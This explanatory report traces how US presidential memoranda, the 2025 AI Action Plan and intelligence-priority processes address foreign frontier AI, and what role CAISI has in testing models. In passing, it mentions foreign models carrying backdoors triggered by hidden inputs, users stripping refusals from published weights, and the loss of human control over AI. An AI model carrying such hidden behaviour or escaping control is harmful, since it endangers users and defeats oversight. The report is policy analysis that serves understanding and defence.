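# US government mandates to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI development

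## How does the US government decide what its intelligence agencies collect?

Since 2024, two presidents, the White House staff and Congress have given US agencies written instructions about artificial intelligence (AI) in other countries, above all China. The instructions cover how foreign companies and governments build AI, what they use it for and how they try to acquire American technology. They matter most for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the best performance available. Most of the agencies concerned belong to the Intelligence Community (IC), a group of 18 organisations that includes the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the IC with the help of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

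President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, set out a broad policy on AI and national security. President Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). An AI Action Plan issued in 2025 makes recommendations, and Congress has added its own requirements. It is not obvious whether any of these measures covers how foreign developers handle the risk of mass harm from their systems, or only the developers' capabilities, their thefts and the threats they pose to US security. This is partly because of the process that turns a president's directive into work for intelligence officers.

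### From a president's concern to a report

The President's Intelligence Priorities, a list of the subjects on which a president most wants intelligence, are at the top of that process. Under the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-12* (2022), which Biden signed that July, the deputies of the National Security Council's members meet at least every two years to update the list and recommend it to the President. If the deputies cannot agree, the decision goes to the members, and if they cannot agree either, it goes to the President.

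ODNI then responds to the list with the National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF), a classified ranking that guides what the IC collects and analyses. In the NSA's *NIPF* (2003), an official who worked on the first version described it as a matrix linking intelligence issues to particular places or organisations. If that design has survived, AI in China could have a very different rank from AI in France. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, called the framework "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for running US intelligence. Outsiders therefore lobby over it. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, used its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community* to urge the President to place some foreign technology and economic subjects in the framework's top two tiers.

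ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework* (ICD 204), a January 2021 directive, sets the rules for the framework. Cabinet secretaries and the heads of intelligence agencies propose priorities, and senior specialists for each topic adjudicate among the proposals. Only the DNI may change the result, whether on the President's instruction, after a routine review or in response to a new development. Agency heads and managers can also recommend subjects for less attention. Biden's NSM-12 created a faster process for emergencies, under which the DNI, after consulting the national security adviser, may raise any item to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time.

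Even after a topic is ranked high, someone has to write a requirement, which is a question narrow enough for a collector to answer. For example, a president might fear that a Chinese company is about to release a model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen. That concern might enter the matrix under AI or under biological weapons, paired with China. The requirement could then be to find out whether the company tested the model for this ability and what it found. Under ICD 204, the requirement must carry the NIPF code of the priority it serves. The DNI approves requirements and decides between them when they compete for the same collection assets, except where the Secretary of Defense holds that authority.

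The agencies then collect the intelligence. The NSA might intercept messages, the CIA might recruit an employee, and someone should read the company's own technical report. They may get only a fragment, such as an engineer's remark that the team ran out of time for the biology tests. Analysts have to judge whether the engineer was in a position to know and whether the remark fits their other evidence. The DNI sets the standards for that work, and the law requires methods "independent of political considerations", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024). The finished judgement may go into the President's Daily Brief. It may also go to heads of departments, senior commanders and Congress, who are all listed as recipients in the statute published on GovInfo, the government's publishing site.

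The government uses performance reviews and budgets to get agencies to act on its intelligence priorities. ODNI tracks what agencies have produced on each priority through a central library of their reports, and the DNI reports to the President every year on how well they have responded. By law, the DNI must also base budget guidance to the agencies on "intelligence priorities set by the President", according to Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018). Congress appropriated $76.5 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

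This account relies on old documents. The latest version of ICD 204 listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still cites as its authority a 2003 directive that Biden revoked in NSM-12. No replacement for NSM-12 appears to be public. Tulsi Gabbard, as DNI, reorganised ODNI in 2025, so some offices named in ICD 204 may have moved or closed, but the sequence of steps is probably still right.

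*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Jay Clayton, the current Director of National Intelligence, was also taking on the White House's AI portfolio. The official who directs collection on foreign AI is therefore also one of the main users of that intelligence. This could make collection requirements more precise, but it could equally tempt analysts to tell him what suits his policy.

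### How binding is an instruction?

Here, "mandate" means any written instruction to intelligence agencies. Mandates vary widely in force, depending on who can change them, whether they come with deadlines or funding, and who checks that agencies comply.

A statute has the greatest force, and only Congress can change one, with the President's signature or over his veto. A statute can set deadlines for reports, attach conditions to spending and create new offices. Congress usually gives orders to the intelligence community through annual intelligence authorization acts. It passed the first in 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Authorization Legislation*. The House and Senate intelligence committees monitor compliance, as does an inspector general within the intelligence community.

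Even so, ODNI can fail to produce a report that a statute requires. The House Intelligence Committee complained in *House Report 116-565* (2020) that ODNI had not delivered an unclassified report on Saudi officials' responsibility for the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, although the law explicitly required it. The committee then wrote another bill that would suspend certain activities with Saudi Arabia until ODNI complied. A DNI who preferred not to publish a legally required report on Chinese AI could likewise fail to deliver it.

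A presidential directive binds the agencies because the President runs the executive branch. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* concludes that a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order and stays in force when a new president takes office. But the new president can quickly revoke it, as Trump did with NSM-25. Congress has less power over directives than over its own statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) distinguishes directives that rest on a statute, which Congress can override by law or refuse to fund, from those that rest on the President's constitutional powers, which Congress may be unable to repeal.

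Directives often contain deadlines, but not for every task. NSPM-11 gives agencies 90 or 120 days for many tasks but sets no deadline for the one that concerns collection on foreign AI, section 4(e). A president also cannot appropriate money, so the memorandum applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". No one can go to court to enforce it, and the agencies, the DNI and the White House staff mostly settle compliance among themselves.

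Policy recommendations, such as those in the AI Action Plan, have no legal force of their own. They come with no funding, agencies can ignore them without breaking any rule, and the White House can drop them without notice. But agency heads read them as a sign of what the President wants, and officials can later turn them into directives, budget lines or intelligence requirements.

This order of legal force is a poor guide to what agencies do day to day. ODNI's *First 100 Days* (April 2025) describes how Gabbard, in about three months, redirected IC efforts towards the southern border and recognised drug cartels as a top threat, in line with the President's commitments. A statute that requires one report a year on foreign AI but assigns no collectors may affect collection less than a changed priority number in the NIPF.

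### Three different jobs

Public documents about AI and intelligence tend to run together three activities that call for different people and produce different knowledge.

Foreign intelligence on AI covers what a rival's laboratories, such as China's, can build, what they plan and what their government will let them do. Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 falls into this category. Protecting American AI from spies is counterintelligence, which studies the people trying to steal the technology. It includes guarding against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which can copy some of the other model's abilities without access to its internals. Testing a foreign model that anyone can download is closer to product testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body outside the intelligence community, can do that work without secret sources.

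An order to catch spies who target American AI is easy to mistake for an order to study foreign AI laboratories, even when reading the text. In NSM-25, Biden told the National Security Council staff and ODNI to review the President's intelligence priorities and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF) within 90 days. The stated purpose was to improve "identification and assessment of foreign intelligence threats to the United States AI ecosystem", which is counterintelligence. Counterintelligence officers may well learn about a rival in the process, since what its spies try to steal suggests what it lacks, but they would have no particular reason to ask how carefully it tests its own models.

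Testers can measure what a downloadable model will do, including whether it refuses dangerous requests, but not what its makers knew when they released it. The most advanced systems may never be made available. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec pointed out that China runs non-public models, which leaves outsiders with "limited visibility into their true capabilities".

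### What a catastrophic-risk posture consists of

Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass harm from AI, either through misuse, such as making biological weapons, or through loss of human control over AI systems. A developer's or government's catastrophic-risk posture is what it believes and does about that risk. Beliefs are hard to observe, but conduct is easier, and collectors can look for five specific kinds of conduct.

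One is dangerous-capability testing, which means checking before release whether a model can help with serious harm. In NSM-25, Biden directed the Commerce Department to lead voluntary tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", and left nuclear risk to the Energy Department. That list concerned testing by US agencies, but the same questions could be asked about a laboratory in Hangzhou. A collector would want to know whether the developer ran such tests, what the results were, and whether anybody with the power to stop a release read them.

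Safeguards are the measures that follow from such tests: training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, watching for abuse, and limiting who gets access. Users can remove many of these from a model that anyone can download, so the decision to publish it is also part of the posture.

The security of the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, also matters. Anyone who copies them has the model without any filters or monitoring that the developer applied to it. US interests conflict here, because weak security at a foreign laboratory helps US intelligence collectors but also helps terrorists and other states.

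Incident handling covers who notices when a system causes harm or acts outside its instructions, who shuts it down, and whom they tell. In NSPM-11, the White House defined "AI incident response" around degraded performance and lost data, including malfunctions and attacks. Because that definition describes a broken system, it fits poorly when a model works perfectly while helping someone build a weapon, which is the case that matters most for catastrophic risk.

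A decision to delay or stop is probably the most telling evidence, because the developer loses money or position by it. It is also the easiest to misread, because a release delayed for safety looks much like one delayed for lack of chips, and only someone who knows the internal argument can tell which it is.

Governments have postures in the same sense, through the tests they require, the incidents they make companies report and their power to halt a project. A report on capabilities would not show any of this. Two laboratories could have equally strong models, and a ranking by performance would place them level even if only one had a working process for stopping a dangerous release.

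### What classification hides

The process for setting intelligence priorities is publicly documented, but the entries in the NIPF and their ranks are secret. Under ICD 204, ODNI prepares a version for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so some officials in those countries may know where Chinese AI ranks.

Whole directives can be secret too. Presidents must normally publish executive orders in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but they don't have to publish national security directives, as the Federation of American Scientists' *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013) explains. Many of these directives stay classified for years or decades, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House has released *National Security Memorandum/NSM 13* (2022), on counterterrorism abroad, only with passages blacked out. A later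 presidential directive on foreign AI could therefore already exist without any public record of it.

Other orders sit in classified annexes to public documents. Biden attached one to NSM-25, partly on countering adversaries' use of AI, and in NSPM-11 the White House promised another within 90 days. Congress uses annexes even more heavily. The House Intelligence Committee put most of its explanations and directions for 2021 into one. It is disputed how far these annexes bind agencies. The committee wrote that the executive branch "shall strictly comply" with them. Robert Litt, then ODNI's general counsel, argued that only the schedule of sums has the force of law and that agencies ordinarily follow the rest out of respect for Congress. His letter appears in *ODNI*, a Federation of American Scientists post on annexes to intelligence bills. A congressional staff member told the federation that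 the committees expect agencies to comply and that they do. An annex can therefore direct real work. The federation found that the annex to the 2014 authorization act, for example, required the DNI to set up oversight of a shared computer system for the IC. The public may not see an annex even decades later.

The public texts are therefore good evidence of what a president or Congress was willing to ask for openly, but much weaker evidence of what the agencies collect. A secret requirement may cover foreign safety testing even if a memorandum doesn't mention it, and a subject that a memorandum does name may have received a low rank and few analysts.

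## What did the October 2024 National Security Memorandum order?

Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, less than two weeks before the presidential election. He had told his staff to write it a year earlier, in Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw (2025) counted more than 80 tasks that the memorandum requires of agencies. Most concern how US agencies should buy, test and use AI. The few that concern foreign intelligence services are in section 3.2, on protecting American AI.

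### Orders against theft and sabotage

Biden began section 3.2 by judging that foreign states "almost certainly" want to obtain American advances in AI and use them for their own security goals. He listed methods such states had used before, including research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage.

The 90-day review of intelligence priorities in section 3.2(b)(i) followed from this judgement. It was to cover foreign spying on AI and related industries, such as chip design and production. An officer working on such a threat would ask who is recruiting engineers at an American laboratory and what the recruiters want them to steal.

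In section 3.2(b)(ii), Biden gave ODNI and several departments 180 days to identify "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. A node might be a factory that makes a part every AI data centre needs. The agencies then had to keep reducing those risks. This work requires some knowledge of a rival's intentions, but mostly knowledge of one's own weak points. Shaw thought a better picture of the supply chain could also help the United States and its allies exploit their strong positions in it.

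The last order in the section was for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies. The committee had to consider whether a deal would give a foreign party access to proprietary knowledge of how to train or use powerful AI.

Outside readers interpreted these orders as counterintelligence. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts them under that heading. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, described the review of priorities as a way to assess foreign threats to the US semiconductor industry. Bloomberg Government headlined its 2024 article *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft*. All of them worked from the public documents, so their agreement is good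 evidence of what section 3.2 means but not of what the classified annex contains.

### Did Biden order agencies to track rivals' AI?

NSM-25 is often summarised as an order to agencies to track how adversaries develop and use AI. This summary probably comes from the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024), released with the memorandum, which says that it "directs actions to track and counter adversary development and use of AI". The Record repeated the phrase in *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge*. If the summary were right, NSM-25 would have been a mandate to collect foreign intelligence on rivals' AI programmes, like section 4(e) of the 2026 memorandum.

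The memorandum's public text does not order anyone to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI development. The closest wording is in the opening section, where Biden recalled that US institutions had responded to earlier technological changes with new systems for "tracking and countering adversaries' attempts to wield cutting-edge technology", but he did not assign anyone to do the same for AI.

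Two other assignments did call for some study of foreign AI, but Biden gave both to economic advisers. The chair of the Council of Economic Advisers had 180 days to analyse the market for AI talent in the US and overseas. The director of the National Economic Council had the same time to coordinate an assessment of American AI companies' competitive advantage, and doing that well would require knowing about their competitors. The suggested topics were chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and its electricity supply, and companies large enough to build frontier models, but not how carefully anyone tests those models.

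Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, welcomed that assessment in the center's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments on the memorandum. But he argued that the government had no way to combine the IC's findings on technology abroad with analysis of trends at home. He thought this was why Washington often learned too late that it had fallen behind. An office that combined the two might also have been a natural customer for intelligence on foreign laboratories.

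White House staff used narrower language when they described the intelligence task specifically. They said the memorandum made "collection on our competitors' operations against our AI sector" a top-tier intelligence priority. The target is a foreign spy service's operation against an American company. Collection could still be aggressive, since the surest way to learn what the service is stealing may be to get inside it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the same account that day at the National Defense University. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan (2024) said the new priority concerned "adversary threats against our AI sector" and would bring more money and people to the work.

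These statements go further than the memorandum's published orders on the top-tier ranking, the warnings to companies and the tracking of adversaries' AI. Sullivan and the fact sheet described the ranking as a decision the President had already made, but the public text only orders a review and recommendations. The White House also said that the memorandum directed agencies to give AI developers timely counterintelligence information, but the public text only states a general policy of providing "appropriate Government assistance".

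Biden's staff may also have been summarising the classified annex, or the fact sheet may simply be loosely worded. The annex seems the likelier explanation for the ranking, because Sullivan described a concrete effect on staff and resources. It is harder to say which explanation fits "track and counter". The safest summary is that Biden publicly ordered a review meant to improve the detection of spying on American AI, and that his staff said he had also ordered agencies to track adversaries' AI, without citing a clause.

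On a call with reporters the evening before the memorandum's publication, an official warned of "a strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China", according to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024). The remedy offered on the call was for US agencies to adopt AI faster, although fear of surprise would normally be a reason to watch rivals more closely. The four reporters who asked questions raised autonomous weapons, voluntary commitments by companies, unreliable AI tools and export controls, but not intelligence on foreign laboratories.

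Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*, reported that the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the memorandum left national security agencies to police their own use of AI. The technology trade group ITI praised the role the memorandum gave to the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI).

### The classified annex

Maher Bitar, a senior official on the National Security Council staff, said in June 2024 that part of the memorandum would stay classified, according to CSIS. In the public text, Biden mentioned only one subject of the classified annex, countering adversaries' use of AI. An official on the White House press call said that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". Section 6 of the memorandum also requires agencies to report on the tasks the annex assigns them.

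The annex may have ordered collection on Chinese laboratories, but countering an adversary's use of AI could equally mean defending networks against AI-written malware, exposing forged videos or defeating a drone. Those tasks require intelligence on what a hostile army or spy service has deployed, not on how a commercial laboratory decides whether a model is safe to release. But agencies responsible for countering AI systems would also want warning of the next ones, which would lead them to the companies building those systems. The companies' safety tests could then become relevant, though nobody outside government can tell whether the annex made them so.

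As CSIS pointed out, the public memorandum doesn't name China, so the lack of a public order about Chinese laboratories is weak evidence that the annex doesn't contain one.

### What the memorandum did about safety

Biden defined "AI safety" as the mechanisms through which people and organisations reduce harm from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior". This covers misuse and at least part of what people mean by loss of control, and it applies to developers of any nationality. An intelligence requirement based on this definition would have covered much of a foreign developer's approach to catastrophic risk. A separate definition of "AI security" covered the protection of models from theft.

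In section 3.3, Biden set out how US agencies would test AI models. The AI Safety Institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the building of other models with such abilities. The NSA had 120 days to work on rapid classified testing for cyber dangers, and the Energy Department had the same deadline for nuclear dangers. Every year the institute was to tell the President what the tests had found, whether the problems needed fixing and whether the fixes worked.

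An intelligence officer would ask much the same questions about a foreign laboratory's own tests. Biden assigned these questions to the institute, which depended on developers' cooperation and served mainly as a point of contact for American industry. The memorandum did leave some room for foreign models, because it required the Energy Department's new facilities to be able to receive open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and did not restrict these to American ones.

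In CNAS's comments, Caleb Withers argued that classified tests were necessary to understand the full risk from frontier models "in the hands of U.S. adversaries". He reasoned that governments hold specialised data that can make a model much better at dangerous tasks. Such tests would help the United States judge how dangerous an adversary could make a model, but would provide little evidence of how cautious the adversary was.

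Biden also considered how American safety work might look from abroad. Agencies planning classified tests for biological and chemical dangers had to make sure that no one misconstrued the tests as "offensive capability development". US analysts could make the same mistake if they saw a Chinese laboratory testing whether a model could help make a pathogen. They would need to know a good deal about Chinese safety practice to tell a precaution from a weapons programme, but section 3.3 does not require anyone to acquire that knowledge.

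The institute would have struggled to take on more work. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight tasks due in the following year for which the institute was fully or partly responsible, and judged that it lacked the money and staff to carry them out.

Section 5 relates more closely to foreign safety practice. It gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms of safe AI, including "guidance on engaging with competitors". Diplomats would struggle to write useful guidance without some idea of which precautions those competitors already took. Yet the partners Biden named for State were the Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, the US mission to the United Nations and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). He did not include ODNI or the CIA. State could still have asked them for help, but no clause required them to provide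 it.

No public clause of NSM-25 directs any agency to collect or analyse information on how foreign developers or governments keep AI safe. Publicly, the administration used talks to learn how China thought about AI risk. Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed in San Francisco to hold a dialogue on AI risk and safety, and American experts met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan said that such talks helped "to better understand risks and counter misperceptions". In talks, however, a government learns what the other side chooses to disclose, and intelligence is one of the few ways to check it.

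### An earlier plan to watch cloud customers

Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, provided for a different way to learn about foreign AI, through American cloud companies that rent computing power to foreign developers. In section 4.2(c), Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring those companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until the department set its own criteria, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations on a sufficiently powerful cluster.

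A report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The department could ask for more, but the order itself did not require reports to describe safety tests or safeguards. The reports also would not have covered anything that a Chinese company trained in its own data centres.

The Commerce Department published a proposed rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Republican platform had promised to overturn the order, and Shaw noted that conservatives particularly disliked its separate reporting requirements for AI developers.

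### Deadlines after the change of president

Biden left office 88 days after signing NSM-25. Of the public deadlines that ran from the date of signature, only two fell within his term, and both were for setting up committees. The tasks that matter most here fell due under Trump:

| Task | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Review of intelligence priorities | National Security Council staff and ODNI | 22 January 2025 |
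| Strategy on international AI norms | State Department | 21 February 2025 |
| List of weak points in the AI supply chain | ODNI with other agencies | 22 April 2025 |
| First reports on all tasks, including the annex | Seven departments and other bodies | 21 July 2025 |

The American Institute of Physics observed in FYI, its science policy news service, that this left much of the work to the next administration's discretion. Chilukuri made the same point in CNAS's comments.

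The review of priorities was due two days after the inauguration. Writing that January, Shaw thought the White House would probably finish it before then, and that its recommendations would help shape Trump's priorities. This forecast was reasonable. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a December interview, Biden's special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, claimed that the administration had completed every task in Executive Order 14110 on time. He also expected "far more continuity than not" under Trump. Even if the review was finished on time, it would produce only recommendations, which the new President and his DNI could adopt or ignore. Protection against Chinese espionage had support in both parties, so that part had a good chance of surviving.

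The July reports would be more informative. Biden required ODNI, on behalf of the IC, to give "a detailed accounting" of what it had done under every section and under the annex. The CIA, the NSA and two other agencies each had to supply an account, which ODNI would attach in full. If ODNI wrote this report, the report should show whether NSM-25 led to any collection on foreign AI development. But it was meant for the President and nobody had to publish it, so the public might not see it even if ODNI delivered it on time.

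NSM-25 formally remained in force until June 2026, when Trump rescinded and replaced it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The reports due in July 2025 were therefore still legally required, but the requirement ended before the second annual round would have been due in July 2026.

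## What did the 2025 AI Action Plan assign to the intelligence agencies and CAISI?

Three days after revoking Biden's Executive Order 14110, President Trump ordered a new AI policy. The White House published the result, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. The Wilson Center, a think tank, counted 103 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security in its review, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). One recommendation explicitly calls for intelligence on foreign frontier AI, which the public text of NSM-25 does not do. Like the rest of the plan, this recommendation has no legal force of its own.

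### Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that agencies prioritise, collect and distribute intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". It named five participants: the IC, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council (NSC) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science. The full text is in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

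The recommendation's wording is broad. A "project" can be an unannounced training run or a government laboratory's work on a military system. "Foreign" covers both a company in Paris and one in Hangzhou. Almost any frontier system "may" have national security implications, so an analyst could cite the recommendation to justify asking whether a Chinese developer guards against misuse. But an agency could also satisfy it by reporting chip counts and test scores, because the White House did not say what the agencies should find out.

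The plan also names no lead agency for this recommendation, although many of its other recommendations begin with "Led by". Only the DNI can raise the priority of foreign AI projects in the NIPF, and the plan gives the DNI no deadline for doing so. If CAISI's engineers wanted to know how a Chinese laboratory had trained a model, they would have to persuade an intelligence agency to turn their question into a requirement, and the plan assigns nobody to help them.

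In a collection of staff reactions published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Oliver Guest welcomed the recommendation. He recalled that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seemed to catch many policymakers completely off guard, although some open sources had pointed out its importance months earlier. If he is right, better distribution of that information might have prevented the surprise without any new intelligence collection.

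The White House put the recommendation under the heading "Enable AI Adoption", in a passage about hospitals and other large organisations that are slow to adopt AI. It would have fitted better under the plan's separate heading on national security risks in frontier models. The placement may just be careless drafting, or it may reflect the preceding item, on how quickly armies and spy services adopt AI.

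### Related assignments

Several other recommendations concern foreign AI or the chips it runs on, and each of these has a lead:

| Recommendation | Lead | Working with |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | None named | IC, Energy Department, CAISI, NSC, OSTP |
| Comparisons of AI adoption by national security establishments | Defense Department | ODNI |
| Assessments of adversaries' AI systems | CAISI | National security agencies |
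| Tests of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points | CAISI | None named |
| Enforcement of chip export controls | Commerce Department | IC officials |

The Defense Department is to "regularly update" joint assessments with the IC, so earlier versions presumably exist. The assessments compare how far the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools. The department and the IC should then adjust their own adoption in response. Intelligence about the use of AI can differ sharply from intelligence about its development. For example, an army can give every officer a mediocre model while the country's best laboratory withholds a much stronger one.

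CAISI's assessments start with the risks foreign AI systems pose to Americans who use them. For example, a Chinese model used by an electricity company might contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The White House asked CAISI to look for such weaknesses and for "malign foreign influence". It also asked CAISI to assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international AI competition. Together, these topics come close to an unclassified intelligence estimate of a rival's AI sector, but they do not include the rival's own safety testing or its plans for handling an accident.

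The Action Plan says, under a heading on free speech, that CAISI should research how closely Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish the results "as appropriate". A tester might ask a model about the Tiananmen Square killings in English and Chinese, then compare both answers with the official account. A developer that can train a model to avoid discussing Tiananmen probably has some of the technical means to make it refuse questions about pathogens, but a censorship test cannot show whether it has done so.

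The White House wanted Commerce and intelligence community (IC) officials to watch for countries through which exporters divert advanced American chips to prohibited buyers. Commerce could then check more often who actually uses the chips, especially in countries where it has no export control officer. Peter Wildeford of IAPS cited a *Financial Times* report that smugglers had taken more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China while the White House was writing the plan. His colleague Onni Aarne welcomed the IC's involvement but warned that the Commerce bureau responsible would need more money to act on what it learned. Intelligence on chip diversion also helps analysts estimate how large a model a Chinese company could train, but not how carefully the company would release it.

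The plan also recommends protecting American AI companies from hackers and insiders, which is counterintelligence. It assigns the lead to the Defense and Homeland Security departments, CAISI "and other appropriate members of the IC". Read literally, this includes CAISI in the intelligence community, but CAISI is not an intelligence agency.

### American models as a preview

In the plan's section on national security testing, the White House reasoned that, because the United States is ahead in AI, the risks American models pose today are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess" soon. It listed the risks as cyberattacks, the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and new security vulnerabilities.

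Suppose CAISI tests a new American model and finds that it can break into a common type of hospital network without human help. If Chinese developers are nine months behind, US agencies have about nine months to get hospitals to fix the flaw before a Chinese model can exploit it. The agencies can learn of this threat from the test, without intercepting Chinese communications, but intelligence collectors still have to find out how large the gap is, because a two-month gap would call for a very different response.

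The forecast is reasonable for general abilities such as programming, which leading developers everywhere pursue with similar methods. It is weaker for a specialised military or biological model that has no American equivalent, and it fails where a foreign developer is ahead. It also depends on testers seeing the best American models early. Oscar Delaney of IAPS described the plan as "relatively light on transparency" from American developers, whose internal models may be ahead of anything an adversary has. If a company used its strongest model privately for half a year, and CAISI tested only what the company sold, the tests would give much less warning.

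Even an accurate preview of a foreign model's abilities would not show what safeguards it will have. Developers in different countries can reach similar abilities because they read the same research, use similar chips and sometimes distil each other's models, but safeguards depend on choices that companies and governments make. An American company whose model can help with a pathogen might filter its answers, screen customers and keep the weights secret. A Chinese company that reaches the same ability a year later might do the same, or it might publish the weights and let anyone remove the refusals. A test of the American model would predict the ability in both cases, but the Chinese model would be far more dangerous if its weights were published.

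The White House referred to "risks" that adversaries will "possess", as if risk were part of a model's abilities. Evidence from American models doesn't support assuming that foreign developers will copy American precautions, or that they will take none, but an official who relied on the forecast might assume either.

This matters for loss of control as well as misuse. Guest and his colleague Joe O'Brien argued that the plan's focus on a race with China downplayed the danger of powerful AI systems that no human controls. They suggested that the two countries might agree to keep features that make AI easier to control, such as reasoning written out in human language. American negotiators would want to know whether Chinese laboratories already keep that feature, and they could not learn this by testing American models.

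### What is CAISI?

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new centre would review foreign systems, coordinate with the intelligence community and the Defense and Homeland Security departments, and represent the United States in international discussions on AI governance, so it had a role in studying foreign AI before the Action Plan appeared. Shaun Ee and O'Brien of IAPS counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the plan and noted that its survival had been uncertain six weeks earlier.

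CAISI changed its name again in autumn 2026, probably because Trump directed agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes its role as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems.

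CAISI had no statute of its own in June 2026. That month the House Science Committee approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, an administration can rename CAISI, change its tasks or close it far more easily than it could with an agency created by Congress.

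CAISI's budget is small. The congressional spending agreement for fiscal year 2026 allowed it "up to" $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), put the current level at $11.0 million and the administration's request for 2027 at $28.0 million. Congress's 2024 appropriation for the National Intelligence Program was about 7,000 times CAISI's current budget. The tasks listed for the larger 2027 budget include analysing Chinese frontier models and assessing the state of AI progress, which are close to the plan's own assignments. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

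Gates and Szakal gave no staff numbers, but *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, allows a rough estimate. It put the cost of an expanded CAISI at $59.2 million a year, with 100 employees at about $342,000 each, including overheads. At that rate, $11.0 million would pay for about 32 people and leave nothing for computing power. The expanded CAISI would have ten people monitoring Communist Party influence in models and five monitoring "international adversarial risks", so a much smaller staff must cover the same subjects more thinly.

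CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the administration had hired and fired one within days in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

Control of CAISI has meanwhile moved towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing the news site The Information, that in about April 2026 the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI. Three senior officials were due to move to the White House and report to the two men. Two unnamed former officials told AP that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House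 office. The move could bring CAISI's findings to decision-makers faster, but critics told AP that it could also lead officials to soften or bury findings awkward for the technology industry.

### What can a testing body add to intelligence work?

CAISI can use its tests to check intelligence reports. Suppose the CIA obtains a slide on which a Chinese company claims that its model matches the best American one at finding software flaws. The claim might be honest, or exaggerated for investors. Once the company releases the model, CAISI can give both models the same tasks and compare the scores. Repeated tests would also show whether the gap between the two countries is growing or shrinking, which the preview argument depends on.

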